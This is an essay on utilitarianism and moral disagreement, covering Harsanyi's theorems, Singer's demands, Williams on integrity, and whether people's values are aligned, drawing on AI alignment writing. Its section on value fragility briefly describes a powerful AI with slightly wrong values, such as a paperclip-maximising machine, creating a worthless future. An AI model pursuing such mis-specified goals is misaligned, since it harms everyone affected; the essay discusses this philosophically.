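Most people misjudge probabilities, but that doesn't refute probability theory. Similarly, people's failure to maximise wellbeing doesn't show that they have no reason to do it. The analogy is limited, though, because we can check a theory of probability against proofs and long runs of dice, whereas moral philosophers often test a theory against their judgements about cases. If those judgements are evidence, widespread disagreement with utilitarianism after reflection counts against it in a way that people's failure to live by it does not.

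A utilitarian can answer by deriving the theory from principles people already accept. Harsanyi tried this in two ways in the 1950s.

In his first argument, an impartial observer must choose how to run a society without knowing which member she will be. She has an equal chance of being each person, with that person's tastes and circumstances. If her preferences among gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, she will choose the society that gives her the highest expected utility, which equals the average utility of its members. When the number of people is fixed, that society also has the highest total utility.

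Suppose the society consists of Leila and Tom. One policy gives each of them a utility of 40, while another gives Leila 100 and Tom nothing. The observer can expect 40 from the equal policy and 50 from the unequal one, so she chooses the unequal one. Rawls used a similar device but thought people behind a "veil of ignorance" should protect themselves against the worst result, which would favour the equal policy.

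Harsanyi's other argument, known as his aggregation theorem, doesn't ask anyone to imagine being somebody else. It has three premises:

- Each person's preferences among gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
- The moral ranking of those gambles satisfies them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two options, the moral ranking is indifferent between them.

It follows that the moral ranking ranks options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. For Leila and Tom, the sum is *a* · U(Leila) + *b* · U(Tom). We need a further premise to make both weights positive, such as that an option is morally better if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. To make the weights equal, we also need a common scale for the two utilities and the assumption that swapping Leila's and Tom's places makes no moral difference.

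A coin toss shows why the theorem leaves no room for equality as an extra good. Leila and Tom can either get 50 units of utility each for certain, or toss a fair coin that gives one of them 100 and the other 0. Each expects 50 from the toss, so both are indifferent between the options, and the moral ranking must be too. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, the value of the toss is the average of the values of its two possible results, so the equal outcome must also have that value. Someone who thinks that the two unequal results are equally bad, and that the equal outcome is better than either, has to reject one of the premises.

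Some people will happily reject the premise that the moral ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The doctor who would rather toss a coin for the kidney than pick a patient is one of them. The theorem doesn't prove her wrong, but it shows what her view commits her to.

### Sen's objection

Sen objected in the 1970s that Harsanyi's sum isn't a sum of wellbeing, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities also reflect how cautious people are.

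Suppose that Leila's and Tom's utilities are the square roots of their wellbeing. One policy gives Leila 100 units of wellbeing and Tom none, and another gives each of them 36:

| | Leila 100, Tom 0 | Leila 36, Tom 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing | 100 | 72 |
| Total utility | 10 + 0 = 10 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

A utilitarian would choose the first policy, but Harsanyi's rule favours the second. To get from his theorem to utilitarianism, we have to also assume that a person's utility rises in exact proportion to her wellbeing. Under this assumption, nobody would accept slightly less wellbeing on average to avoid a risk of having very little.

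I think Sen is right that the theorem doesn't establish utilitarianism. But the theorem is still a serious problem for anyone who accepts its premises and wants to give equality extra weight after adding up utilities.

### Would people be utilitarians if they judged impartially?

Harsanyi also had a reply to evidence that people are selfish or partial. Such evidence concerns the preferences that guide daily life, and a person's ethical preferences might be utilitarian even if she gives nothing to charity.

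Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, gives a reason to take this distinction seriously. He considers people who care about both their own prosperity and how equal their society is. If one person's choices have almost no effect on everyone else, and her two concerns are suitably separate, she will choose as if she cared only about herself. If she could set policy for everyone, she might choose a more equal society and accept a lower income. A rich woman who claims every available tax relief may therefore sincerely want a tax system with fewer reliefs.

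Her daily choices are therefore a poor guide to her ethical preferences, but those preferences need not be utilitarian. She might want equality for its own sake. Manski also notes that some people want to increase certain inequalities.

Experiments on impartial judgement have had mixed results. Caviola and Greene report that people who reason behind a veil of ignorance are more likely to favour the greater good in sacrificial dilemmas. If you had an equal chance of being any of the six people in the footbridge case, pushing would raise your chance of survival from one in six to five in six. But most of Moore's participants preferred an equal division to a larger total, even though they had no stake in the health department's decision. The veil leads people to think about their own prospects, which may be why it leads to more utilitarian judgements than detachment alone does.

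### How much can morality ask?

In 1972 Peter Singer argued that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Most people agree that a man who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even if he ruins his clothes. Singer thinks distance makes no moral difference, so the same man should give the price of the clothes to save a child abroad. The same reasoning then applies to his next purchase.

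Utilitarianism can require severe sacrifices. Suppose that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, and that someone consumes fifty times as much as the people she could help. If there were enough of them and her money reached them, then with a utilitarian weight of 1, she would give up 98% of what she had, leaving her as poor as they were. Critics say that a theory with this implication must be wrong, because morality has to leave people room to live their own lives.

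One response is to let people favour themselves within limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory on which an act is permissible unless an alternative would be both better for other people and better on a weighted total that counts the agent's own wellbeing ten times. Suppose you have two painkillers and need both to stop your pain, while each of two strangers needs only one. Keeping them scores higher on the weighted total, by 10 to 2, but giving them away is better for the strangers, so you may do either.

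This fits the common view that large sacrifices are optional, but the encyclopedia acknowledges that the choice of ten seems arbitrary. A weight of ten also isn't very lenient. The woman who consumes fifty times as much as the people she could help would have to give until she consumed only ten times as much, which means giving up 80% of her consumption. The theory would have to count her wellbeing about fifty times as much as theirs to let her give almost nothing. If common morality lets people keep nearly everything, it puts a very low weight on strangers' wellbeing.

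Singer replies that our usual standards may be too low. People judge how much it is reasonable to give partly by what others give, and almost everyone they look at gives little. He also distinguishes what a person ought to do from what it is useful to demand of her in public. A lower standard that many people meet may do more good than a higher one that most ignore. A utilitarian might therefore ask people for only 10%, but she would still have to say that most of them ought to give more.

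### Integrity

Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that utilitarians misunderstand a person's relation to her own acts and commitments, even when they reach the right answer.

In one of his examples, George is an unemployed chemist who strongly opposes chemical and biological weapons. He has a family to support and can get a job in a laboratory that develops these weapons. If he refuses, another chemist will take the job and pursue the research more eagerly. A utilitarian seems bound to tell George to accept, since his family would benefit and the work would go more slowly.

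Williams objects that utilitarianism treats George's deepest commitment as one more preference to be added to the total, and requires him to set it aside whenever other people's plans make that the best option. The objection doesn't rest simply on the guilt George would feel. If he can't give that commitment any special role in his decisions, it is hard to see how his life is his own. Anna's van raises a milder version of the same issue, because a utilitarian sees no fundamental difference between breaking a promise and failing to stop someone else from breaking one.

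Peter Railton replied in 1984 that a consequentialist doesn't have to think about consequences all the time. He imagines Juan, who makes an extra trip to see his wife because she is feeling low. The fare could have done more good elsewhere, such as by helping to pay for a well in a village suffering from drought. But if Juan had to justify every trip by its effects, he would be a colder husband, and people who live like that may do less good overall. A sophisticated consequentialist would therefore develop real love for his wife and act on it, but be ready to change his way of life if its results didn't justify it.

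Railton's reply is like Hare's defence of fixed principles, and it works best for Juan, because lasting affection does a great deal of good that we would miss by looking only at a single trip. The reply works less clearly for George. Railton might say that people with firm principles do more good over a lifetime. But if this job were a clear exception, Railton would have to say that George ought to take it, even if a good character makes George unable to.

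As Brown notes, Railton also suggests that knowledge, autonomy, solidarity and respect may be good in themselves, along with happiness. That would give a consequentialist another reason to value Juan's marriage. But a utilitarian can't use this part of the reply, because it gives up the claim that only wellbeing matters.

### Sidgwick's two kinds of reason

Although Sidgwick was a utilitarian, he couldn't resolve the conflict between impartiality and self-interest. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he argued that one person's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view of the universe". But he also thought it reasonable for each person to care especially about her own happiness, because the difference between her and other people is real and important.

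Acting for everyone's good often serves a person's own good too, since kind and honest people tend to live well. But sometimes a person can save several others only by giving up her own life. Sidgwick thought she would have an impartial reason to do it and a self-interested reason not to. He saw no rational way to decide between these reasons unless a just God compensated her afterwards.

If Sidgwick was right, people's failure to be impartial isn't always a failure of reason. Someone who gives strangers a weight of 0.1 may be responding to both kinds of reason rather than neglecting one. But Sidgwick gives her no way to show that the weight should be 0.1 rather than 0.01 or 0.9, so she can't assume that the compromise she finds comfortable is the right one.

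### Can psychology discredit an intuition?

Greene thinks psychology can weaken some intuitive objections to utilitarianism. People are much less willing to sacrifice the man on the footbridge if the bystander has to push him than if the bystander can use a trapdoor. But as Caviola and Greene point out, if a friend phoned from the bridge to ask what to do, you wouldn't ask which method he would have to use. If an intuition depends on something we don't think matters, we should trust it less.

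They don't claim that science alone can show this. An experiment can establish that pushing affects people's judgements, but the claim that it shouldn't is a moral judgement. Greene also thinks that many philosophers who appeal to rights and duties are inventing justifications for their emotional reactions.

The philosopher Selim Berker replied in 2009 that this argument rests entirely on the moral judgement. If we know that pushing is morally irrelevant, we can dismiss its effect without knowing which parts of the brain are involved or whether the reaction is emotional. This seems right about the brain scans, but experiments are still useful for finding out what our intuitions respond to, since few people would have guessed how much pushing affects them.

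The argument also gives Greene grounds to dismiss fewer moral judgments than he needs to. In the study that he and Caviola cite, 41% of people did not approve of dropping a man onto the track to save five others, even when nobody had to push him. Some of them may think it wrong to use a person as a tool, and that view could be right even if pushing is morally irrelevant.

A broader argument of this kind applies to partiality. Caviola and Greene suggest that people may favour themselves and their families because evolution rewarded it, rather than because there is a good moral reason to. In 2012 Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer used a similar argument to try to resolve Sidgwick's conflict. They argued that evolution easily explains why self-interest seems rational to us, but not why we would think that a stranger's good matters as much as our own, so it gives us reason to doubt only the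 first belief.

But besides impartiality, utilitarians need the belief that suffering is bad, and evolution explains that belief at least as easily as it explains a mother's love for her child. Animals that didn't mind being burned would not have lived long. If an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit a mother's belief that she should save her own child first, a utilitarian has to explain why it doesn't also discredit the belief that any child's suffering is bad.

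## If people are not utilitarians, are they unaligned with one another?

Even if most people give a stranger's wellbeing only a small fraction of the weight they give their own, their values don't have to conflict. Two people can each put their own family first without ever getting in each other's way. Conflict is also possible among people who devote their lives to everyone's wellbeing, because they can still want opposite things.

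Much recent writing on this question comes from debates about artificial intelligence. Researchers ask whether a powerful machine's aims would be "aligned" with human aims, and critics ask which humans they mean. This has led some writers to ask how well people are aligned with one another, though they don't always mean the same thing by "aligned".

### Agreeing, fitting together and caring

Sometimes two people rank outcomes the same way. If two sisters both want their late mother's money to go to the same hospice, each can safely let the other decide where it goes.

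Sometimes two people can both get what they want. Omar wants to fish from the pier at dawn, and Pia wants to swim there at noon. Neither cares whether the other has a good day, but their plans don't conflict. If there were only one hour of daylight, they would want to use it differently.

Sometimes two people care about each other's good even though their preferences conflict. A father who sends his daughter to bed at eight cares about her a great deal, although they rank possible bedtimes in opposite orders.

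None of these relations guarantees the others. Suppose two friends are in a sinking boat with a single life jacket, and each insists that the other take it. They care deeply about each other, but only one of them can get his way. Two egoists with two life jackets would have no conflict, even though neither cares about the other.

### Utilitarians who want opposite worlds

A classical utilitarian counts happiness in favour of an outcome and suffering against it, while a negative utilitarian wants only to minimise suffering. If a thousand people each enjoy 100 units of happiness and endure 1 unit of suffering, the classical utilitarian thinks their world is 99,000 units better than an empty one, and the negative utilitarian thinks it is 1,000 units worse. Both are perfectly impartial. Carlsmith notes in *An even deeper atheism* that the two tend to think in similar ways and even read the same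 blogs. Yet with unlimited power, the classical utilitarian would aim for a world full of bliss, while the negative utilitarian would aim for an empty one.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, describes a less extreme disagreement. One person thinks wellbeing is pleasure, and another thinks it is getting what you want. Today they would both fund hospitals, because illness stops people from enjoying themselves and from doing what they want. But if they could improve lives far beyond anything now possible, they would disagree about how to do it. The most pleasant life might be a state of unvarying bliss, in which a person had hardly any desires.

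Even people who agree that only pleasure matters can disagree about what pleasure is, which experiences contain the most of it, and what sort of brain or machine would produce it most efficiently. Hedonium is hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Carlsmith imagines classical utilitarians splitting into factions that favour "hedonium-1" and "hedonium-2". Each faction might think the other was wasting the universe.

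Utilitarians can disagree about the recent past too. Forethought notes that the United States would now have more than a billion people if its birth rate had never fallen below four children per woman. A utilitarian who counts total wellbeing may see the shift to smaller families as an enormous loss, but one who counts average wellbeing has no such reason to regret it.

Partial people often have nothing to fight over. Two mothers who each put their own child first will both be content if the local school has room for both children. If it has only one place left, they will compete for it, even if each values the other's child 90% as much as her own and both children would benefit equally. Two utilitarian mothers who agreed on the facts would avoid this conflict by letting the place go to whichever child would gain more from it. Utilitarians who share a theory of wellbeing avoid disputes about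 whose good should come first, but they can still disagree about what would benefit people.

### A toy example

An invented example shows how much agreement depends on what is at stake. Nadia and Sam each give their own good a weight of 1 and the other's good a weight of *w*. Both also want clean air in their town and give it a weight of *s*. Nadia's weights for her own good, Sam's good and clean air are (1, *w*, *s*), and Sam's weights for the same three things are (*w*, 1, *s*).

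We can measure their agreement by the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 if the lists point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. To calculate it, we multiply the matching weights, add the results, and divide by the product of the lists' lengths. Both lists have a length of √(1 + *w*² + *s*²), so

agreement = (2*w* + *s*²) / (1 + *w*² + *s*²).

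If *w* is 0.1 and neither of them cares about the air (*s* = 0), their agreement is 0.2/1.01, or about 0.20. If *s* is 2 instead, their agreement rises to 4.2/5.01, or about 0.84, even though they care no more about each other.

Suppose that random events change each good independently, and that the changes all follow the same bell curve centred on zero. The cosine is then the correlation between Nadia's and Sam's opinions of the events. It also determines how often they would agree on whether an event was good or bad, which is 56% of the time when the cosine is 0.20 and 82% when it is 0.84.

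Nadia and Sam might also have opposite views about something. Suppose Nadia wants the town to put up a statue of a general and gives it a weight of *d*, while Sam opposes it and gives it a weight of −*d*. This subtracts *d*² from the top of the formula and adds *d*² to the bottom.

| | *w* | *s* | *d* | Agreement | How often they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoists with nothing in common | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
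| Partial people with nothing in common | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 56% |
| Partial people who want clean air | 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 0.84 | 82% |
| Partial people who disagree about the statue | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | −0.76 | 23% |
| Impartial people who disagree about nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Impartial people who disagree about the statue | 1 | 0 | 2 | −0.33 | 39% |

Impartial people who strongly disagree about the statue agree less often than egoists do. Each cares about the other's good as much as their own, but cares more about the statue than about either.

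Real choices seldom change one good without changing another. When Nadia and Sam split a restaurant bill, each pound she saves is a pound he has to pay. If a pound does them equal good and each gives the other's good a weight *w* of 0.1, she gains 0.9 for each pound she shifts to him, and he loses 0.9. They disagree about any shift in the cost, even if they both value clean air. So we can't say how well two people are aligned, in the sense of ranking outcomes alike, until we know which choices they face.

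### Value fragility, applied to people

The most pessimistic view of how people's values compare starts from an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, that human values are fragile. A powerful AI with almost the right values could still create a future worth almost nothing, because leaving out one value can be enough to ruin it. For example, an AI that cared about everything people care about except avoiding boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. One that didn't care whether people were in touch with reality might put everyone in something like Nozick's experience machine.

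Carlsmith explains the reasoning behind this claim. Two sets of values may agree closely about the options people normally have, but hardly at all about the many additional options that an agent with enormous power has. If the agent picks the best of all its options by one set of values, that option may be no better by the other set than one picked at random.

People with different values could agree about ordinary choices but disagree about extreme ones. Suppose one person values only pleasure, and another values pleasure multiplied by variety. A dull week scores 10 for pleasure and 10 for variety, and a good week scores 20 for each, so both people prefer the good week. Then someone finds a way to switch off boredom and repeat the best hour of a person's life endlessly, which scores 1,000 for pleasure and 0 for variety. The first person thinks this is fifty times as good as the good week,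 while the second thinks it is worthless.

Carlsmith then asks whether this reasoning applies to other people as well as machines. Yudkowsky's usual example of an agent with worthless aims is a machine whose goal is to turn everything into paperclips. But several of Carlsmith's friends would approve of endlessly repeated bliss, or of happy lives in experience machines. If they still approved after careful reflection, they would be much like the paperclip machine by Yudkowsky's standards.

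He supports this worry with a passage by the blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks moral systems agree about familiar cases because people built all of them to fit those cases. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict rules all think it's good to give to charity and bad to steal from the poor. But Alexander jokes that if each followed their system to its extreme, the utilitarian would fill the universe with rats on heroin, the believer would spend all their time singing hymns inside giant jewelled cubes, and the rule-follower would become a libertarian. Alexander compares this to the train lines around San Francisco, which share several stops before running to opposite ends of the map.

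Carlsmith describes the idea that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough as a "thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis", and a suspiciously convenient one. Yudkowsky thinks that a machine reflecting on its aims could end up with almost any aims, because failed predictions help correct false beliefs but nothing similar corrects a machine's aims. Carlsmith asks why people would be different. Their minds are also full of conflicting impulses, which each person resolves in her own way. People do start out more alike than a person and a machine, but nobody has shown that they are alike enough to end up agreeing.

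Partiality makes agreement even harder. Carlsmith observes that if Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants good things for Sally, they don't want the same outcome, and the same is roughly true of people who favour their own families or communities. Such desires might be satisfied once people had plenty, leaving more impartial concerns to guide them, but this too is an assumption that needs defending.

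This line of thought becomes absurd when followed to its end. If small differences in values are disastrous, a person can't trust anyone else to shape the future. She can't fully trust her future self either, since reading a book or falling in love might change her values slightly.

Carlsmith explores this conclusion without accepting it. He says the reasoning depends on many questionable assumptions, and we need to know much more about when and why similar sets of values diverge. He also cites Katja Grace's objection that computer programs that learn to draw human faces almost never leave out the nose, even though one could call faces fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. Yudkowsky's examples, like the missing nose, remove something important altogether, but two people are more likely to differ in how much they value boredom or variety than in whether they value them at all.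 Carlsmith thinks a great many people would create a future far better than paperclips.

He is also wary of judging people by what they would do as rulers of the universe. Nobody meets that standard, and society has never depended on everyone having the same utility function. It depends partly on shared norms and partly on checks and balances that limit each person's power, so we don't need to know what each of us would do with absolute power.

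This seems right to me, and it weakens any argument that people will conflict because they are partial. The argument from value fragility is a reason not to give anyone unlimited power, including utilitarians. A woman who mostly cares about her children and her garden has no reason to replace all existing people with something that produces wellbeing more efficiently, but Carlsmith notes in a follow-up essay that a sufficiently powerful utilitarian would, at least in theory, have one.

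### How alike are people's values today?

Surveys can partly test Alexander's claim that people agree about familiar cases. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) asked people to rate 56 or 57 values, such as honesty, wealth and pleasure, as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 (opposed to their principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). The researchers used 45 of the ratings to score ten broad types of value. They studied representative or nearly representative samples in 13 countries, about 14,000 teachers in 56 countries, and about 19,000 students in 54.

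The average order was much the same in all three groups. Benevolence (concern for people one is in regular contact with) came first. Independence of thought and action came second, alone or tied with universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Power came last. In 83% of the samples, the ratings correlated at .80 or higher with the worldwide average. So in most places people say that they care most about those close to them, and that everyone's welfare matters much more to them than being rich or powerful.

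People may say this only because it sounds good. Schwartz and Bardi reply that answers to their survey correlate with behaviour such as voting and cooperation. They add that in Finland and Israel, people who were keener to make a good impression did not rate values as more important. That is some evidence that the answers are sincere, but it doesn't show how much people would give up for a stranger. An average can also hide a lot of disagreement, and Schwartz and Bardi say that individuals in the same society have quite different priorities.

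People can also share a value without sharing an aim. Two fathers may both put family first, and answer every question in the survey identically, while each tries to get the same job for his own son. Benevolence is the value people rate highest, but each person feels it towards a different set of people.

*A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) compared answers from 86,272 people in 60 countries on 22 measures, including moral attitudes, values and trust. It grouped people by country, religion, income, education, age and sex, and estimated how much the distributions of answers overlapped for each pair of groups. The average overlap was above 90%.

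Hanel and colleagues' method shows how easily a real difference can seem bigger than it is. Yemenis trust science more than Americans do, and the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, yet the two groups' answers overlap by 80%. Even a difference of 0.8 standard deviations between two averages, which psychologists conventionally call large, leaves an overlap of 69%. The lowest overlap they report between two countries' trust in science is 42%, for India and Libya, and even there the typical person in both countries trusts science more than not. People differed more by nationality than by the other categories, according to Science Trends' *People from different countries age groups and with different formal education level*, which gives an overlap of about 86% in a comparison of British and Polish people.

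But a high overlap between groups doesn't mean that people agree. Suppose that in each of two countries, half the people support the death penalty and half oppose it. The countries overlap completely, yet two people picked at random, whether from the same country or not, will disagree half the time. Hanel and colleagues found that you can usually infer little about someone's values from her country, religion or income. Most disagreement is therefore between people in the same group. This is good evidence against the idea that whole peoples have opposed values, but it doesn't show how much any two neighbours have in common.

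### Would people agree if they thought for longer?

Yudkowsky has suggested that people have more to argue about than two machines would. A machine that makes paperclips and one that makes pencils don't disagree about anything and merely have different goals. He advised against thinking of other people this way. He thought even a psychopath may share a moral frame with the rest of us, if the psychopath would, knowing all the facts, choose to take a pill that made him care about other people.

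*Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's more recent book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more cautious. It describes people's moral frames as overlapping imperfectly. New facts can settle some disputes. When it became clear that leaded petrol was damaging children's brains, for example, politicians who disagreed about how far governments should control business could still agree that this was bad. But Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even perfect knowledge would settle every dispute.

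They also answer critics who ask whose values a machine should be aligned with. They mainly want a superintelligent machine not to kill everyone, and they expect that a large majority of people would want this too, whatever else they disagreed about. In the toy example, survival is a shared good with a very large weight, and people don't have to be utilitarians to want it.

Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that today's agreement would survive in a much richer and more powerful world. People agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone had plenty of them, people would have to decide what to use them for, and might disagree. Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform, and might not last if the pressure went away. In 1890, for example, under heavy pressure from the American government, the president of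 the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

Another reason is that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk ten metres can't be far apart, but if they walk a hundred miles, a one-degree difference in direction will put them nearly two miles apart.

The comparison explains how people could drift apart, but it can't show that they would, because it assumes that nothing draws them together. Walkers who are all looking for the same hilltop will get closer to one another as they go. Whether people would drift apart therefore depends partly on whether there is a moral truth that they could find by reflection.

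Forethought argues that we shouldn't rely on people's moral views converging, whether or not there is a moral truth. If there is one, most people might find it so strange that they wouldn't want to act on it, or even to learn it. If there isn't, people may make different choices about which intuitions to keep and how much to care about consistency, and so reach different conclusions without making any mistakes.

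Past moral progress may not be a better reason for hope, even though many countries have come to condemn slavery and value democracy. Forethought points out that liberal values may instead have spread because the countries that held them happened to win wars, because those values suit industrial economies, or because trade rewards countries that conform. None of these would make agreement last under very different conditions. People with modern values are also bound to think that history has been moving in the right direction.

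Some people wouldn't act on the conclusions they would reach through reflection, even if they knew what those conclusions were. Suppose a man suspects that, after years of careful thought, he would see no justification for putting his wife's interests ahead of anyone else's. He may still buy her a birthday present. In Harsanyi's terms, his ethical preferences might one day match everyone else's while the preferences that guide his life still favoured his wife.

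Forethought also gives a reason to doubt that humans in particular would all converge on the same values. If something about the world draws people towards the same values, it might draw other intelligent beings there too. Otherwise, what people have in common is probably too little to make them agree on every detail of the best possible future. But people could fall well short of that very demanding standard and still agree about nearly everything that now affects a stranger's life, including whether he should have enough to eat.

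### Living together without agreeing

People don't need the same values to live together. For example, the households in a village might each want clean water from their own tap and not care whether anyone else has any. They would rank outcomes very differently, but they would all vote for a plan to pipe water to every house, as long as it cost them no more than a plan that served only their own. No household needs to be in charge, as long as the plan includes it.

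People can also want other people's preferences to be satisfied. If Anna wants her brother to be happy in the way he prefers, her aim changes when his preferences do, and she doesn't need an exact description of his values. This is an answer to value fragility, which concerns agents that pursue a slightly wrong description of values as hard as they can. But it works only for the people whose preferences she cares about. She also has to find out what her brother wants, and she can't learn that from his behaviour alone.

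Carlsmith calls this attitude being nice, and thinks most people have something like it. A nice person treats somebody's wish not to be killed as a reason not to kill him, even if she doesn't value the life he leads. She doesn't have to weigh every preference equally. Carlsmith rejects the theory that we should simply satisfy everyone's preferences, partly because it would count the preferences of sadists.

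He adds that people avoid many conflicts by respecting boundaries. He imagines a liberal society with a sect of kind, law-abiding people who spend their spare money on paperclips and pile them up in their back gardens. Their neighbours may think this is a waste, but they think the same of trashy television and stamp collecting. A liberal society expects people to follow certain rules, such as not stealing or killing, and to leave each other a good deal of freedom, but it doesn't expect them to have the same utility function. That freedom has limits, since nobody may torture a child even in his own home, and people disagree about where to set them.

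Carlsmith says utilitarianism is in some tension with this kind of tolerance, because a utilitarian cares how much wellbeing there is in everyone's garden. A two-level utilitarian could reply that a society that lets people manage their own lives usually does more good than one that interferes. But she would tolerate the stamp collector because of the results, while many of his other neighbours just think how he lives is none of their business.

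When people do care how others behave, they can sometimes strike a bargain. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote about such bargains in 2015, calling them moral trade. In Forethought's example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter, so he agrees to recycle if she stops dropping rubbish. Suppose keeping the agreement takes each of them 1 unit of effort, and each values the other's change at 5. Each gains 4, and both think the world is better for it, although neither has persuaded the other of anything.

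Sometimes one project can satisfy two sets of values. People who value only pleasure and people who value wisdom could create a society that was both happy and wise. Some people are also easy to satisfy. Forethought imagines most of humanity settling for a pleasant civilisation in our own galaxy, while a minority of total utilitarians fill all the other galaxies they can reach with as much wellbeing as possible. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

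People find it hardest to bargain when each wants as much as possible of a slightly different thing. Two people who worship different gods may each find it easier to make a deal with an environmentalist than with each other, despite their apparent similarity, because no act of worship honours both gods. Rival utilitarians could have the same difficulty. Suppose a family wants one acre of a hundred for a garden, and a utilitarian wants to use as much of the land as possible to produce wellbeing. If the family takes its acre, it gets everything it wants and the utilitarian gets 99% of what she wants. If two utilitarians with incompatible theories of wellbeing share the land equally, each gets only half. So people whose desires are partial and limited can be easier to live with than people whose concern for the good has no limit.

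Bargaining allows threats as well as compromise. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her money. Bob will probably wish he had never met her, whether he pays or not. Forethought thinks that carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of what people gain from trade, especially if suffering matters more than happiness.

Those who have nothing to offer or withhold can't bargain. Forethought notes that oppressed groups have often won better treatment by protesting and going on strike, but that chickens can't do either. A very poor stranger on another continent has only a little more bargaining power. His wants may not conflict with what rich people want for themselves, but he still won't get help from them unless some of them care whether he gets what he wants.

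## How much does a stranger's wellbeing depend on what other people value?

Joseph lives on $700 a year in a country that Claire has never visited. Claire lives on $60,000 and has no particular feelings about him. She could still send him money, refuse to profit from something that injures him, buy coffee that he picked, or vote for a government that spends some of her taxes on vaccines for his children. How much she values his wellbeing strongly affects whether she sends him money, but hardly affects whether she buys the coffee.

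### When is a further dollar worth giving?

Suppose again that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption. A dollar then does Joseph 60,000/700 times as much good as it does Claire, so if her weight on a stranger is *w*, the gift is worth making by her own standards when

*w* × (60,000/700) > 1.

The ratio of their incomes is about 86, so she gives if *w* is above 0.012, or 1.2%. Even the preprint's estimate, that people weigh a stranger's payoff only a ninth as much as their own, is about ten times what Claire would need.

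Once she starts, and on the same assumptions as before, she should continue until she consumes only 700/*w* dollars:

| Claire's weight on a stranger | What she keeps | Share she gives away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.011 | $60,000 | 0% |
| 0.013 | $53,800 | 10% |
| 0.023 | $30,400 | 49% |
| 0.1 | $7,000 | 88% |
| 1 | $700 | 99% |

According to this model, someone who gives a tenth of her income to the very poor cares only slightly more about them than someone who gives nothing. That is hard to believe, because it would mean that nearly everyone has a weight of about a hundredth or less, and that people who pledge 10% all happen to fall just above the threshold. More likely, neither people who give nothing nor people who give 10% make this calculation.

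Even someone who did the calculation would have to use her own beliefs about charity, which may be wrong. If Claire thinks only a tenth of her donation would reach anyone like Joseph, her threshold rises from 1.2% to 12%. If she also thinks he lives on $2,100 a year, it rises to 35%. If she then gives nothing, we can infer only that her weight is below 35%, so she may still care about strangers a good deal.

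The error can also go the other way. If a charity does ten times as much good with a dollar as Joseph would get from the cash, the true threshold is about 0.12%. Someone who knew this and still gave nothing must either care very little or not be weighing wellbeing at all. Few donors know how much charities differ, so this inference rarely applies. Correcting Claire's belief that nine tenths of her money goes missing could help Joseph as much as making her care ten times as much about him.

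### Hurting a stranger for money

People who give strangers almost nothing are often reluctant to hurt them. In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014) had 80 people choose between combinations of money and painful electric shocks, such as seven shocks for £10 or ten for £15. The person choosing always received the money, but the shocks would go to that person in half the choices and to an anonymous stranger in the other half. The experimenters carried out one of the choices at the end.

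On average, people gave up about twice as much money per shock to spare the stranger as to spare themselves, both when they could pay to reduce the number of shocks and when they could earn more by increasing it. This implies a weight on the stranger of about 2, more than 150 times the weight Claire would need to send Joseph a dollar. The earlier experiments on pain also implied a weight above 1.

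Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, found the same reluctance to profit from a stranger's pain. But when they asked people to take shocks themselves so that a stranger would earn money, most were very unwilling. Someone who valued a stranger's good twice as much as her own would have agreed readily. The participants seem to have objected strongly to being paid for another person's pain, and to have been much less interested in making that person better off.

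People may also overestimate how firmly they hold this objection. In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall and colleagues gave participants a pound in each of twenty rounds. Participants could spend any part of it to weaken an electric shock to another person and keep the rest. People who only imagined the choice said they would give up much more than people gave up when the money and shocks appeared real. When the researchers described the imaginary situation in more detail, including what participants stood to earn, the answers came closer to what people actually did.

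These experiments are compatible. Crockett's participants wanted more money for hurting a stranger than for being hurt themselves, but many still agreed to let the stranger receive some shocks if they were paid enough. FeldmanHall's participants were willing to let a stranger be hurt for less money than people had expected.

Both experiments also make the harm unusually easy to see. A participant knows how many shocks she is causing, or how strong they are, and that nobody will get them unless she agrees. If Claire buys a cheap shirt from a factory with locked fire exits, she doesn't know whether anyone will be hurt, and her purchase alone will probably make no difference. Someone who would turn down £15 to spare a stranger three shocks may therefore buy the shirt, so we can't assume that people will protect Joseph as they protect the stranger in the laboratory.

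### Do strangers need other people to be good?

Adam Smith observed in 1776 that the butcher, the brewer and the baker provide our dinner to earn a living rather than out of benevolence. Some people in the debate about AI and human values conclude from this that most people are selfish, if we count concern for family and friends as selfishness, and that strangers do well anyway. A trader who cheats his customers will lose them, and a thief can rarely be sure of escaping. Even a wholly selfish man wants laws against fraud, because they protect him too.

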